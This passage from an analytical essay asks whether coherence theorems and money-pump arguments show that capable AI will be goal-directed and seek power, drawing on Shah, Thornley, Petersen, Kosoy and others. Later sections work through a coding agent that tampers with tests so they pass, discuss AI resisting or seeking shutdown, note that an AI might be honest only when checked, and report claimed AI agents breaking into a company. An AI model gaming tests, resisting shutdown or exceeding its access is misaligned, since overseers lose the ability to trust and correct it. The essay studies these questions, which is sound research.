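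We could instead define outcomes as world states. An agent is then coherent if we can assign each state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the best course available from its current state, whatever happened earlier. The past matters only as information about the present and future. The round trip is incoherent on this definition if the agent could have stayed put. Ngo sees three problems with this definition.

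The first is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People's values can change through blackmail or brain damage, for example. Ngo doesn't pursue this point, because the more power an AI has to achieve its aims, the more it would lose, judged by its current aims, if they changed.

The second problem is that some reasonable goals aren't about states. You might want to write a book so good that at least one person reads it every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one time wouldn't show whether you had succeeded, because records of earlier years could be missing or forged. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. She wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo also thinks that anyone who follows moral rules or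 tries to act virtuously cares about trajectories, and that almost everybody does this to some extent.

The third problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller will be a little older and have new memories, and may be sunburned. If these details count, San Francisco at the end of the trip is a different outcome from San Francisco at the start, and the trip isn't a circle. We normally ignore such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, an observer will conclude that your preferences are inconsistent, although by then you remember having refused. But the theorems allow an agent to care enormously about that memory.

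I find the third problem the most damaging, because choosing states over trajectories doesn't by itself make the claim rule out any behaviour. A state described in enough detail contains traces of the past, so an agent that cares about every detail of the present can behave as arbitrarily as one that cares about histories. The claim rules out behaviour only if we group states into broad categories such as "in San Francisco with $100". Ngo accepts that the claim could be non-trivial if the categories include only features that humans consider important and that aren't spread over time. He says the standard arguments would then no longer apply, and he would rather use Shah's idea of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. Ngo has since added a note saying that he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by his overall argument. His doubt doesn't affect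 the example of the trip, which is circular only if we count being in San Francisco at the start and at the end as the same state.

### Dreier and the man who wouldn't go mountaineering

Philosophers were arguing about this more than twenty years before Shah's post. John Broome raised the problem in 1991 with the example of Maurice (Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences are circular, yet he seems quite sensible.

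We can remove the circle from his preferences by splitting "home" into "home, and not a coward" and "home, and a coward". He ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second. Philosophers call this *fine individuation*, which means describing outcomes in more detail so that one outcome becomes several. Broome saw that, without limits on the splitting, anyone could remove any circle this way, so the rule against circular preferences would forbid nothing.

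In a 1996 paper on decision theory and practical rationality, James Dreier argued that behaviour alone could never reveal intransitive preferences, which go in a circle like Maurice's. To catch someone choosing in a circle, an observer must see her choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. But the Y she turned down isn't the same option as the Y she took, because she met them at different times and with different alternatives, and she may care about the difference. Shah makes the same point about a robot's policy, where Dreier considers choices between a few options. Shah read the paper after writing his post, said it contained basically all of the post's technical content, and recommended it as the more thorough version.

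Dreier thought that the rule could still forbid something if we asked people about comparisons they could never face. To be consistent, Maurice must prefer "home, and not a coward" to mountaineering. He can never make this choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer, but he can imagine it. His preferences are circular if he says that he would still rather go mountaineering even if there were nothing cowardly about staying at home, but not if he says that he would then rather stay. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes a passage in which Dreier adds that Maurice is irrational if he had never noticed the circle, or had noticed it and didn't care how the options relate to one another.

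Neither Mamou nor Filipović thinks the test works. Filipović describes Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because of peculiar feelings about each pairing. He can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and report whatever imaginary preferences the test requires. If Herb can pass, so can anyone whose preferences go in a circle. Mamou offers a case where the test is too strict. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, but she fails the test applied to him because she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home.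 The outcome she needs to split is Rome. Dreier could reply by testing every possible split, though Mamou thinks this asks too much of the person choosing.

A language model can also answer questions about hypothetical choices. Its answers might be useful evidence, but they are more behaviour, so some utility function over histories will fit them too.

Filipović sees a general difficulty behind these failures. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes count as different, nearly every pattern of preferences becomes acceptable. If something else determines it, we need a separate theory of which differences it is reasonable to care about. Broome took the second route and counted outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Someone forecasting the behaviour of AI also needs a theory, but of which differences the AI will in fact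 care about. Researchers can investigate this, for example by studying how training shapes a system's choices.

### Replies to Shah

#### Restrict utility to world states

Several readers told Shah that nobody had meant utility functions over histories. Yudkowsky's examples are about states and would not show circular preferences if they were about histories. Shah agreed on both points.

The restriction gives the claim content. Suppose that each twitch moves the robot one centimetre, and that its utility depends only on its position, summed over the three positions it reaches. (One reader suggested a similar rule, in which value is proportional to the time spent in each state.) The sequence LRR takes the robot left, back to the start, and then right. If the left position has higher utility than the right, LRL does better because it visits the left position twice. If the right position has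 higher utility, RLR does better. If the two are equal, all three sequences tie. So no utility function over positions makes LRR the single best sequence, and the same is true of RLL. Each of the other six can be the single best. The claim that the robot is doing what it strictly prefers, and cares only about position, therefore rules out two of the eight sequences.

But if the robot keeps a log of its twitches and the log is part of the state, each sequence ends in a different state, and all eight can be best again. One commenter proposed ruling out such logs by stipulation. Shah doubts that restricting utility to states is enough unless the states include only the features that people care about.

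Shah's main answer is that the restriction is an extra assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether an AI will care about states or histories. Shah asks why we should expect an AI to have preferences over states. He thinks there are good reasons, such as that people will want goal-directed systems, but then those reasons support the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't. Yudkowsky's 2026 objection under the post, that training would remove preferences for going in circles, is also a reason of this kind.

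I think this decisively answers anyone who presents the conclusion as a theorem, but it doesn't answer someone who openly makes the assumption about states and defends it.

#### Use everything the system would do

Another critic called it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour fits some utility function. He argued that the construction works less well when we specify everything a system would do in situations that may never arise, and that we can often do this in practice.

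If we fix the outcomes in advance, coherence is a demanding requirement. Three fruits make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to choose one fruit from each pair. Six of these fit a ranking, and the other two are circular. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns of choice, of which about 3.6 million fit a ranking. If an AI chose at random from each pair, its choices would fit a ranking about once in ten million attempts.

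A policy doesn't give the critic enough information, because Shah's construction already starts from a complete policy, including what the system would do after histories that never occur. The construction works because each offer belongs to a different history. To find a circle in the system's preferences, we need to know what it would choose when the same outcomes appear in different pairs.

Dreier's argument makes circular preferences hard to detect in people, who age and remember their earlier choices. Detecting them is easier in an AI, because testers can save its state and give each pair of options to a fresh copy that knows nothing about the other offers. Suppose one copy takes an apple over a banana, another takes a banana over a cherry, and a third takes a cherry over an apple. Neither memory nor the passage of time explains this circle. Someone could still explain it by saying that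 the AI cares which fruit it turned down, so the testers have to assume that it doesn't, but they can state that assumption openly.

Shah conceded that expected utility maximization isn't vacuous if we know the counterfactual behaviour, and said he might change the title of his post to say that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk. But he asked how someone would use this to argue for risk. The argument he was criticising assumes only that an AI is intelligent, which doesn't tell us what it would choose from each pair of options. The critic replied that even an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food has limited resources to use efficiently, so the theorems should yield non-trivial, and perhaps false, predictions about it. Shah agreed that for a particular system it is often obvious what counts as a resource, and that the theorems then have content. He objected only to applying them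 to an AI that we know nothing about except that it is intelligent.

A test like the one with the fruit can show that an existing AI is consistent. It can't support a forecast about an unbuilt AI, because the test needs the AI's choices, which are what the forecast is meant to predict. Passing the test also doesn't show which ranking the AI has. Shah illustrates this with an imaginary universe where nothing happens by chance and an AI can predict everything. If an argument from the theorem to AI risk is sound, it should work there too. But in that universe the axioms require little more than that the AI's choices don't go in a circle, and it is hard to see how anyone could infer an AI takeover from that.

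#### Assume goals from the start

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but denied that Yudkowsky had said they did. On her reading, he claimed that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, which makes expected utility the right mathematical model for such agents.

This defence works for Yudkowsky, but it doesn't help someone who wants to show that AI will have goals. All dogs are mammals, but the fact that your neighbour's pet is a mammal doesn't show that it is a dog. Similarly, if every goal-directed agent is a maximizer, the fact that an AI is a maximizer doesn't show that it is goal-directed.

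Kosoy's version can also be trivial. It rules out circular choices by a goal-directed agent only if we have already decided which outcomes count as the same. Kosoy grants that the claim is vacuous without further constraints, and takes this as a reason to look for better assumptions for studying goal-directed agents.

Shah replied that his post deliberately missed the point of these arguments. He thinks the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should reason, and that we are likely to build such agents, though not because of the theorems. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay and talks come away believing that the mathematics implies goal-directed AI, whether or not Yudkowsky said so. Shah wrote that his post would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years earlier.

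They disagree more about what to build. Kosoy argues that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans for acting in the physical world, and that an AI able to make them would be goal-directed almost by definition. Shah answers that an AI could find plans for people to carry out without pursuing goals of its own, as Google Maps does with routes. Kosoy rejects the comparison because Google Maps works within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own.

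## Check what the coherence theorems assume

In his post, Shah asked what follows if an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will lose by its own standards. Many writers on AI risk describe that premise as a theorem, but the result they cite most often, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944, contains nothing about losing.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about an agent that chooses between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. An agent's preferences between lotteries fit some expected utility calculation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

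- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a high enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than Y for certain, and Y for certain is better than a low enough chance of X.

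The fruit trader's preferences break Transitivity, and the Allais pattern breaks Independence. Adding the same 50% chance of getting nothing turns a certain $1 million into a 50% chance of $1 million, and a 90% chance of $5 million into a 45% chance of $5 million. Under Independence, someone who prefers the certain million to the 90% chance of $5 million should also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million to the 45% chance of $5 million, but most people don't.

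Shah treats the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Suppose a diner chooses among five pizza toppings. Five toppings make 10 pairs, so a full list of her choices between pairs has 10 entries. If her choices are transitive, a single ranking, such as sausage, pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, cheese, gives the same information. Her choices among lotteries over the toppings can't be listed in full, because there are infinitely many lotteries. But if she satisfies the axioms, five numbers, one for each topping, are enough to describe those choices.

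To find the numbers, we give sausage a utility of 1 and cheese a utility of 0. We then offer her either pepperoni for certain or a lottery that gives sausage with probability *p* and cheese otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the pepperoni when *p* is close to 0. The axioms guarantee a point in between where she is indifferent, and if that point is 0.8, the utility of pepperoni is 0.8. Suppose the same method gives 0.5 for mushroom and 0.3 for anchovy. We can now predict a choice she has never faced, between mushroom for certain and a coin flip between pepperoni and anchovy. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, which is more than the 0.5 for mushroom, so she will take it.

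All five numbers came from her choices. If we replace each utility *u* with 1 − *u*, we get a diner who wants cheese most and sausage least, and she also satisfies the axioms. An AI can likewise satisfy them whether it most wants to stay switched on or to be switched off. The theorem doesn't determine which outcomes an agent ranks high or whether a real agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.

### What Thornley found in the cited theorems

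In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley looks for a proof that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the apple dominates the fruit trader's three trades. Thornley examines the results people cite for this claim about agents and concludes that none establishes it.

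| Result | What it assumes | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | The four axioms, with the probabilities given | The agent's preferences fit an expected utility calculation |
| Savage; Bolker-Jeffrey | Similar axioms, without given probabilities | The same, with probabilities drawn from the agent's preferences |
| Cox | Axioms about degrees of belief | Degrees of belief work like probabilities |
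| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets at odds that match its beliefs | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain |
| Complete class theorem | A complete, transitive ranking of actions in each set of circumstances | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero |

Only the last two results concern losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and collects $1 either way. This is a good reason to have consistent beliefs, but someone with consistent beliefs can still have circular preferences.

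The complete class theorem comes closest to what the claim needs. Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment after seeing a test result, so her policy is a treatment for each possible result. If no other policy does at least as well for every illness and better for at least one, then by the theorem there are probabilities for the illnesses that make her policy the best on average. But the theorem assumes a complete ranking of the treatments for each illness. If she can't say whether a longer life in pain is better or worse than a shorter one without it, the theorem doesn't apply to her.

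In a 2007 paper, Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked Completeness, and so assumed that preferences without a circle must form a single ranking. The doctor's preferences contain no circle but don't form a single ranking.

Money pump arguments are meant to close this gap by showing that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose. They are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent will respond to a series of trades. Thornley's main example concerns one of those assumptions.

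### The egg and the album

Completeness is less obvious than it looks, because an agent that picks X half the time and Y half the time isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Thornley points out that there are two ways to lack a preference, and we can tell them apart by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose the first pot if we add an eleventh bill to it. Now suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and Completeness rules it out.

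Philosophers have long used this test to argue that preferences can be incomplete. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions under which such arguments do reveal incompleteness. The test can mislead when indifference isn't transitive. A person who can't taste one extra grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup of coffee and one with a grain more, yet prefer the first cup to the hundredth. She can compare any two cups, so her preferences are complete, but her indifference isn't transitive. Similarly, an AI that ignores a small improvement might have a preferential gap, or it might just be bad at noticing small differences.

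Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a one-dollar fee, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. If lacking a preference meant having equal utilities, A and A-minus would each have the same utility as B, and therefore the same utility as each other, but the agent prefers A to A-minus.

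Suppose the agent owns the egg and knows which two trades are coming. First someone offers the album for the egg. The agent doesn't prefer the egg, so it may accept. Then someone offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept again. It has gone from A (the egg) to B (the album) to A-minus (the egg minus a dollar), although it could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

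The agent may accept each trade, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes that it follow a rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent will then refuse the egg with a fee and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg with a fee to the album.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences in other cases, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y, because the agent likes Y less than X. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then it would like both less than X, so it would have foreseen this and taken X at the start. So an agent can have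 incomplete preferences, fail to be an expected utility maximizer over eggs and albums, and never pursue a dominated strategy.

The qualifier "over eggs and albums" is necessary because some utility function over whole histories of trades also fits this agent. Thornley therefore needs the substantive reading of "maximizer", but so does anyone who uses the money pump to predict the agent's behavior.

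### Replies from readers

Several readers of *There are no coherence theorems* objected to its title because von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem about a kind of coherence. One compared the title to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because some voting systems escape their assumptions. Thornley replied in the discussion that people may reserve the term "coherence theorem" for whatever they like, but the claim about dominated strategies will still have no proof. The readers are right about the title, but their point doesn't repair the argument for AI risk, which uses that claim as a premise.

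Some also thought that Thornley was attacking an extreme position. Few of the writers he quotes believe that every advanced AI must be a perfect maximizer, and Grace had noted that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses may never arise. Thornley explained that he was targeting the weaker claim that every agent that isn't a maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The agent with the egg is a counterexample to this claim too.

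A harder challenge was to describe a powerful and useful AI that has incomplete preferences for a sensible reason. Another reader suggested three reasons. Ranking every pair of options might take too much computation. An AI might learn its values from people, whose preferences have gaps. Or its developers might train it to do nothing when a situation is unlike anything it has met before. Thornley has since added a fourth in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will be useful but still let people switch them off. An agent that is exactly indifferent between running for a short time and running for a long time is like the person with two pots of ten dollars, since a small change in either option could give it a reason to resist or seek shutdown. A preferential gap would survive small changes. If this works, developers can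 choose whether an AI's preferences are complete.

One reader argued that an agent following Thornley's rule will come to look as if it has complete preferences. Once it has swapped the egg for the album and refused to pay a fee to swap back, its choices fit a ranking that puts the album at least level with the egg. If it has already faced most of the choices people might offer it, an observer may see only consistent behaviour. Thornley said he was still working out his view. The objection is strongest for an AI with one long life and a good memory. Testers can avoid it by using fresh copies, as in the fruit example, and offering them a choice between the album and the egg with a fee. If the copies always choose the plain egg over the egg with a fee, but sometimes choose the album and sometimes the egg in both versions, they either have a gap or fail to notice a dollar when the album is on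 offer.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to show that rationality requires each of the four axioms. For Completeness, he wants a money pump in which the agent's preferences compel every step toward a loss. Thornley summarizes the argument as follows.

1. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The egg without a fee is no longer on offer at the second trade, so it can't make accepting the egg with a fee irrational.
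2. Accepting both trades is irrational, because it leaves the agent worse off than it could have been.
3. An irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice.
4. So the first trade must have been irrational. An agent that can have A must take it when the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B.

Gustafsson then uses this last requirement to build a pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to lose.

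The argument depends on its first step, which makes the agent's past irrelevant. Ordinary people often think the past matters. If you turned down a job at £50,000 last week to keep looking, you might refuse the same job at £49,000 today, though you would have been unsure about it if you had never seen the better offer. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan because you made it. If the question is what rationality requires, a defender of Thornley's rule has to answer that kind of argument.

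A forecast about AI must instead assume that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore options they can no longer reach. It is hard to see why they would. An AI agent that records its earlier actions can follow Thornley's rule, which requires little except memory. So Gustafsson could be right about rationality while the forecast is wrong. The point extends to the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

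### The pizza contract

John Wentworth had once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences isn't necessarily pursuing a dominated strategy. Nate Soares convinced him that this was wrong, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why with an example. John and David share a pizza and switch toppings only if both want to. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
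|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

Suppose that over a hundred evenings, 20 end with mushroom after John has vetoed anchovy, and 40 end with anchovy after David has vetoed pepperoni. If both men gave up these vetoes, John would gain 60 points and David would gain nothing, because the 40 points he gains when mushroom becomes anchovy cancel out the 40 he loses when anchovy becomes pepperoni. So they toss a coin when they sign the contract, and David's promise takes effect only on heads. On average, 20 evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy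 to pepperoni. The net effect is that 20 evenings move from mushroom to pepperoni, which gives each man an average gain of 20 points.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that any system with such gaps can gain by filling them in, so these systems will tend to change themselves until they maximize a utility function. They present this as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. For example, the two men think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the contract might not suit both of them if they expected different offers.

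Thornley commented that *Why Not Subagents* considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any trade that some part of the system dislikes. He agreed that an agent that does this can pursue a dominated strategy. If it has the egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, it will refuse the first trade and miss the dollar. But an agent that looks ahead can accept the album as a step towards the egg plus a dollar.

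Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this reply into a set of theorems. Petersen rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that incomplete preferences lead agents to pursue dominated strategies. On Petersen's approach, the agent compares whole plans and avoids any plan whose outcome it likes less than the outcome of another available plan. The agent with the egg would rule out "keep the egg", because it prefers the egg plus a dollar, and could then end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar.

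In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. An agent's commitments may gradually remove its freedom to choose either option, until it acts as if its preferences were complete, and a rule that commits it to a plan at the start might remove that freedom at once. This matters a lot for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which needs the AI's preference gaps to last while it works. It matters less for Petersen's claim about dominated strategies, which needs only an agent that has gaps and avoids such strategies.

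Wentworth and Lorell still have a good point about committees. If an AI system consists of several parts with different aims, and each can block the others, the parts could gain from deals that would make the whole system more like a single maximizer. Whether future AI will be like this depends on how people build it.

### Who would exploit the agent?

Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for Completeness. He suspects it works for his purpose, which is to model how AI will behave rather than to show how it will make decisions. But he has two objections that would apply even if it worked.

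Bales's first objection is that nobody has a money pump for Continuity. The closest thing is an agent that refuses to accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid the outcome whether the risk is 10%, 1% or one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a little more safety for each penny, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. He adds that a capable AI might well behave this way. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might regard infinite suffering as infinitely bad and pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could try to get £100 out of it by threatening infinite suffering, but the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could do more to prevent suffering elsewhere.

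Bales also doubts that AI would gain much from immunity to money pumps. An agent with circular preferences about a rare mineral loses nothing until it meets somebody who knows about the preferences, wants to exploit them, and has some of the mineral to trade. Lying to the agent or threatening it would be a simpler way to exploit it, and would also work on an expected utility maximizer. Bales grants that ordinary events can sometimes drain an agent's resources without anyone exploiting it, as happens to Omohundro's driver. But this is a reason to be consistent about choices that come up often, not about every choice the agent could conceivably face.

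Becoming consistent can also have a downside that the agent itself would care about. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The first AI prefers C to A, so in its view the successor would be spending money to make things worse. By its own preferences, the first AI may do better to leave the cycle in place.

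These doubts are part of why Bales claims only that optimization pushes AI towards coherence. The push should be stronger where someone is likely to exploit the AI, so a forecaster can check who could exploit a particular system.

### Coherence without goals

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further than Thornley by using his rule and Petersen's results to argue that rationality doesn't require Completeness either. They say that many decision theorists already accept this. They also stress that for some simple kinds of utility function, an agent can work out in a reasonable time which choices satisfy the axioms, but for many others it can't. In those cases, it must either approximate, and break the axioms, or satisfy them by giving up even approximate success at its original aims.

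They then argue that even if these problems were solved and advanced AI did satisfy the axioms, we would know little about what it will do, for the reason Shah and Bales gave. Researchers have proved interesting things about what maximizers tend to do, but typically only after limiting which utility functions the maximizers can have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather study how training shapes AI systems, what those systems can feasibly compute, and which kinds will sell or spread.

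They also point out that an AI can be coherent within one task and nowhere else. A tool that generates code can rank programs from best to worst without having any preferences about who should govern France. If its choices among programs satisfy all four axioms, that shows only that it is consistent about programs. The axioms would have to hold over a much wider set of outcomes before we could say anything about its preferences for the world.

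### Three questions for a cited theorem

When an argument about AI relies on a theorem, a reader can ask:

1. *What are its axioms, and why should this AI satisfy them?* Completeness and Continuity deserve the most attention, because they are the easiest to overlook.
2. *What is its domain?* The axioms may apply to beliefs, to pizza toppings, to states of the world or to whole histories, and a result about one of these doesn't carry over to another without further argument.
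3. *Who would exploit an agent that broke the axioms?* The answer should identify somebody with the knowledge, the motive and the means, and explain why the agent couldn't protect itself with a rule like Thornley's.

Suppose a company uses an AI to buy parts for its factory, and someone cites money pumps to predict that the AI will become an expected utility maximizer. If the AI preferred steel bolts to brass, brass to nylon and nylon to steel, suppliers could profit by repeatedly offering it trades, and the company would probably notice the large bill and fix the problem. We can therefore expect the AI to be fairly consistent about parts and prices. But no supplier is offering it trades between possible futures of the world, so we have no similar reason to expect it to have consistent preferences about those, or any preferences about them at all.

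## Find the premise that gives an AI goals about outcomes

An AI can buy bolts consistently without caring how the future of the world goes, so an argument that it will seek power needs some other reason to think it cares. In 2026 a commenter under Shah's post wrote the argument in a form that leaves a space for that reason:

1. Outcomes matter to the AI, because ______.
2. If outcomes matter to the AI, and it is competent enough, it will seek dangerous means to them, such as resources and its own survival.

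The commenter argued that people often assert the second line and leave out the first. Suppose an AI wants only to avoid planning and to act at random. As it gets better at satisfying this desire, it becomes more random, and power never helps it. Whatever fills the blank is the bridging premise. The commenter thinks there are good ways to fill it, and expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and they think the remaining possibilities matter for making AI safe.

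If "coherent" means "effective at bringing about future outcomes", every coherent AI is goal-directed by definition. But then predicting that capable AI will be coherent is just predicting that it will be goal-directed, and the definition gives no reason to expect that. Writers on AI risk have offered four substantive premises, about what buyers want, what training rewards, what happens to agents that are already partly coherent, and which preferences are simple enough for an AI to have.

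### Results and conduct

Two robots are in a maze. One follows the wall on its right, and the other has a map and heads for the exit. In many mazes both get out, so an observer might think they have the same goal. But if the exit were moved to a central room whose walls don't connect to the ones the first robot is following, that robot would go round forever, while the other would walk to the new exit.

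The robot with the map has a preference about a future outcome, being outside, while the other follows a rule about its own conduct. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing what their actions lead to and seeing whether the actions change. An outcome can extend over time. Keeping a city supplied with water for a century counts, because the supply comes after the actions that secure it and depends on them.

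Many agents care about both results and conduct. Suppose a coding agent can repair a bug properly, with a 60% chance that the tests will then pass, or tamper with the tests, with a 95% chance. It values passing tests at V points and counts tampering itself as a loss of 5 points. The proper repair is then worth 0.6V and tampering is worth 0.95V − 5, so the agent tampers when V is above about 14. An agent that cared only about results would tamper whenever V was above zero, and one with an absolute rule against tampering would never do it.

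Each of the three agents can be described as maximizing some utility function over histories, so calling them maximizers doesn't distinguish them. The missing premise has to indicate how much weight an AI will give to outcomes when they conflict with its rules.

An agent can follow rules about conduct and still be effective. Many people refuse to lie even when a lie would help them and nobody would find out. Someone who would never commit murder can still get rich, and working out how much money would change her mind wouldn't make her much richer. But an agent that had only rules and habits would cope badly with obstacles its rules didn't cover, as the robot with its hand on the wall does. Useful AI will therefore probably care about results to some extent. People disagree about how much it will care and how far into the future those results will lie.

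### Buyers want results

Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent robot to twitch on the floor, but added that this was a fact about people, not a consequence of any theorem. He discussed such facts in a follow-up post. The most obvious is that people have goals and will pay for systems that help achieve them. People also tend to know what result they want better than how to get it. For example, a hospital manager who wants fewer missed appointments can't list the steps that would achieve this. If she could, an ordinary program might do the job.

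This premise supports the claim that AI will be goal-predicted within the job someone buys it for. If the job is long and unpredictable, the AI will probably also need to represent the goal and plan towards it.

The premise gives less support to the claim that AI will be long-range, as Shah pointed out. The manager wants the hospital to reach its goal, and she is part of the hospital, so she could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah didn't claim that this would be safe, since a powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler described a similar arrangement for a whole economy. People would meet their needs with many specialised AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, and some of those tasks would be designing new services. In the hospital,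 one service might predict who will miss an appointment and another might write the reminders, and neither would need any preference about attendance next year.

Kosoy doubted that dividing the work between a person and an AI would change much. If the manager can't understand the AI's plan and follows it blindly, she is an extension of the AI. If she can understand it, she might as well let the AI carry it out, which would also be faster. This is a good reason to think that it matters little who carries out a plan, but who chooses the aim matters more. The manager can let the AI carry out a plan without letting it decide what the hospital should try to do next.

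Competition might still push users to give up control over an AI's aims. A hospital that reviews them every morning may fall behind one that does so once a year. But buyers also care how an AI behaves, partly because other people do. An agent that would break any promise to reach its goal will have trouble finding partners, so a market should reward AI that visibly keeps rules. However, an AI may learn to be honest only with those who can check. To show that demand will lead to AI with long-range goals, one would need evidence that buyers will give AI broad aims for long periods, not only that they like results.

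### Training rewards results

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that critics had missed how the argument works in practice. He began with circular trades in fruit, then turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening behaviour that scores well. He argued that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will give lower scores to strategies that go round in circles. Evolution also selected against such strategies in animals, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. One can imagine an AI with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. Yudkowsky thinks this is why OpenAI's agents were able to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do it.

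A small calculation shows how such training works. Suppose an AI goes round the fruit circle with probability p and otherwise keeps its apple. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, training shifts the AI towards circling in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (score for circling − score for keeping the apple)

If the score is the number of cents left at the end, circling scores three less. At p = 0.5 the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−3) = −0.75, so p falls, and it keeps falling until the AI almost never circles. If the score doesn't depend on money, the difference is zero and training doesn't change how often the AI circles. Yudkowsky is right about any waste that lowers the score, but the calculation gives no reason to expect training to remove preferences that don't lower it.

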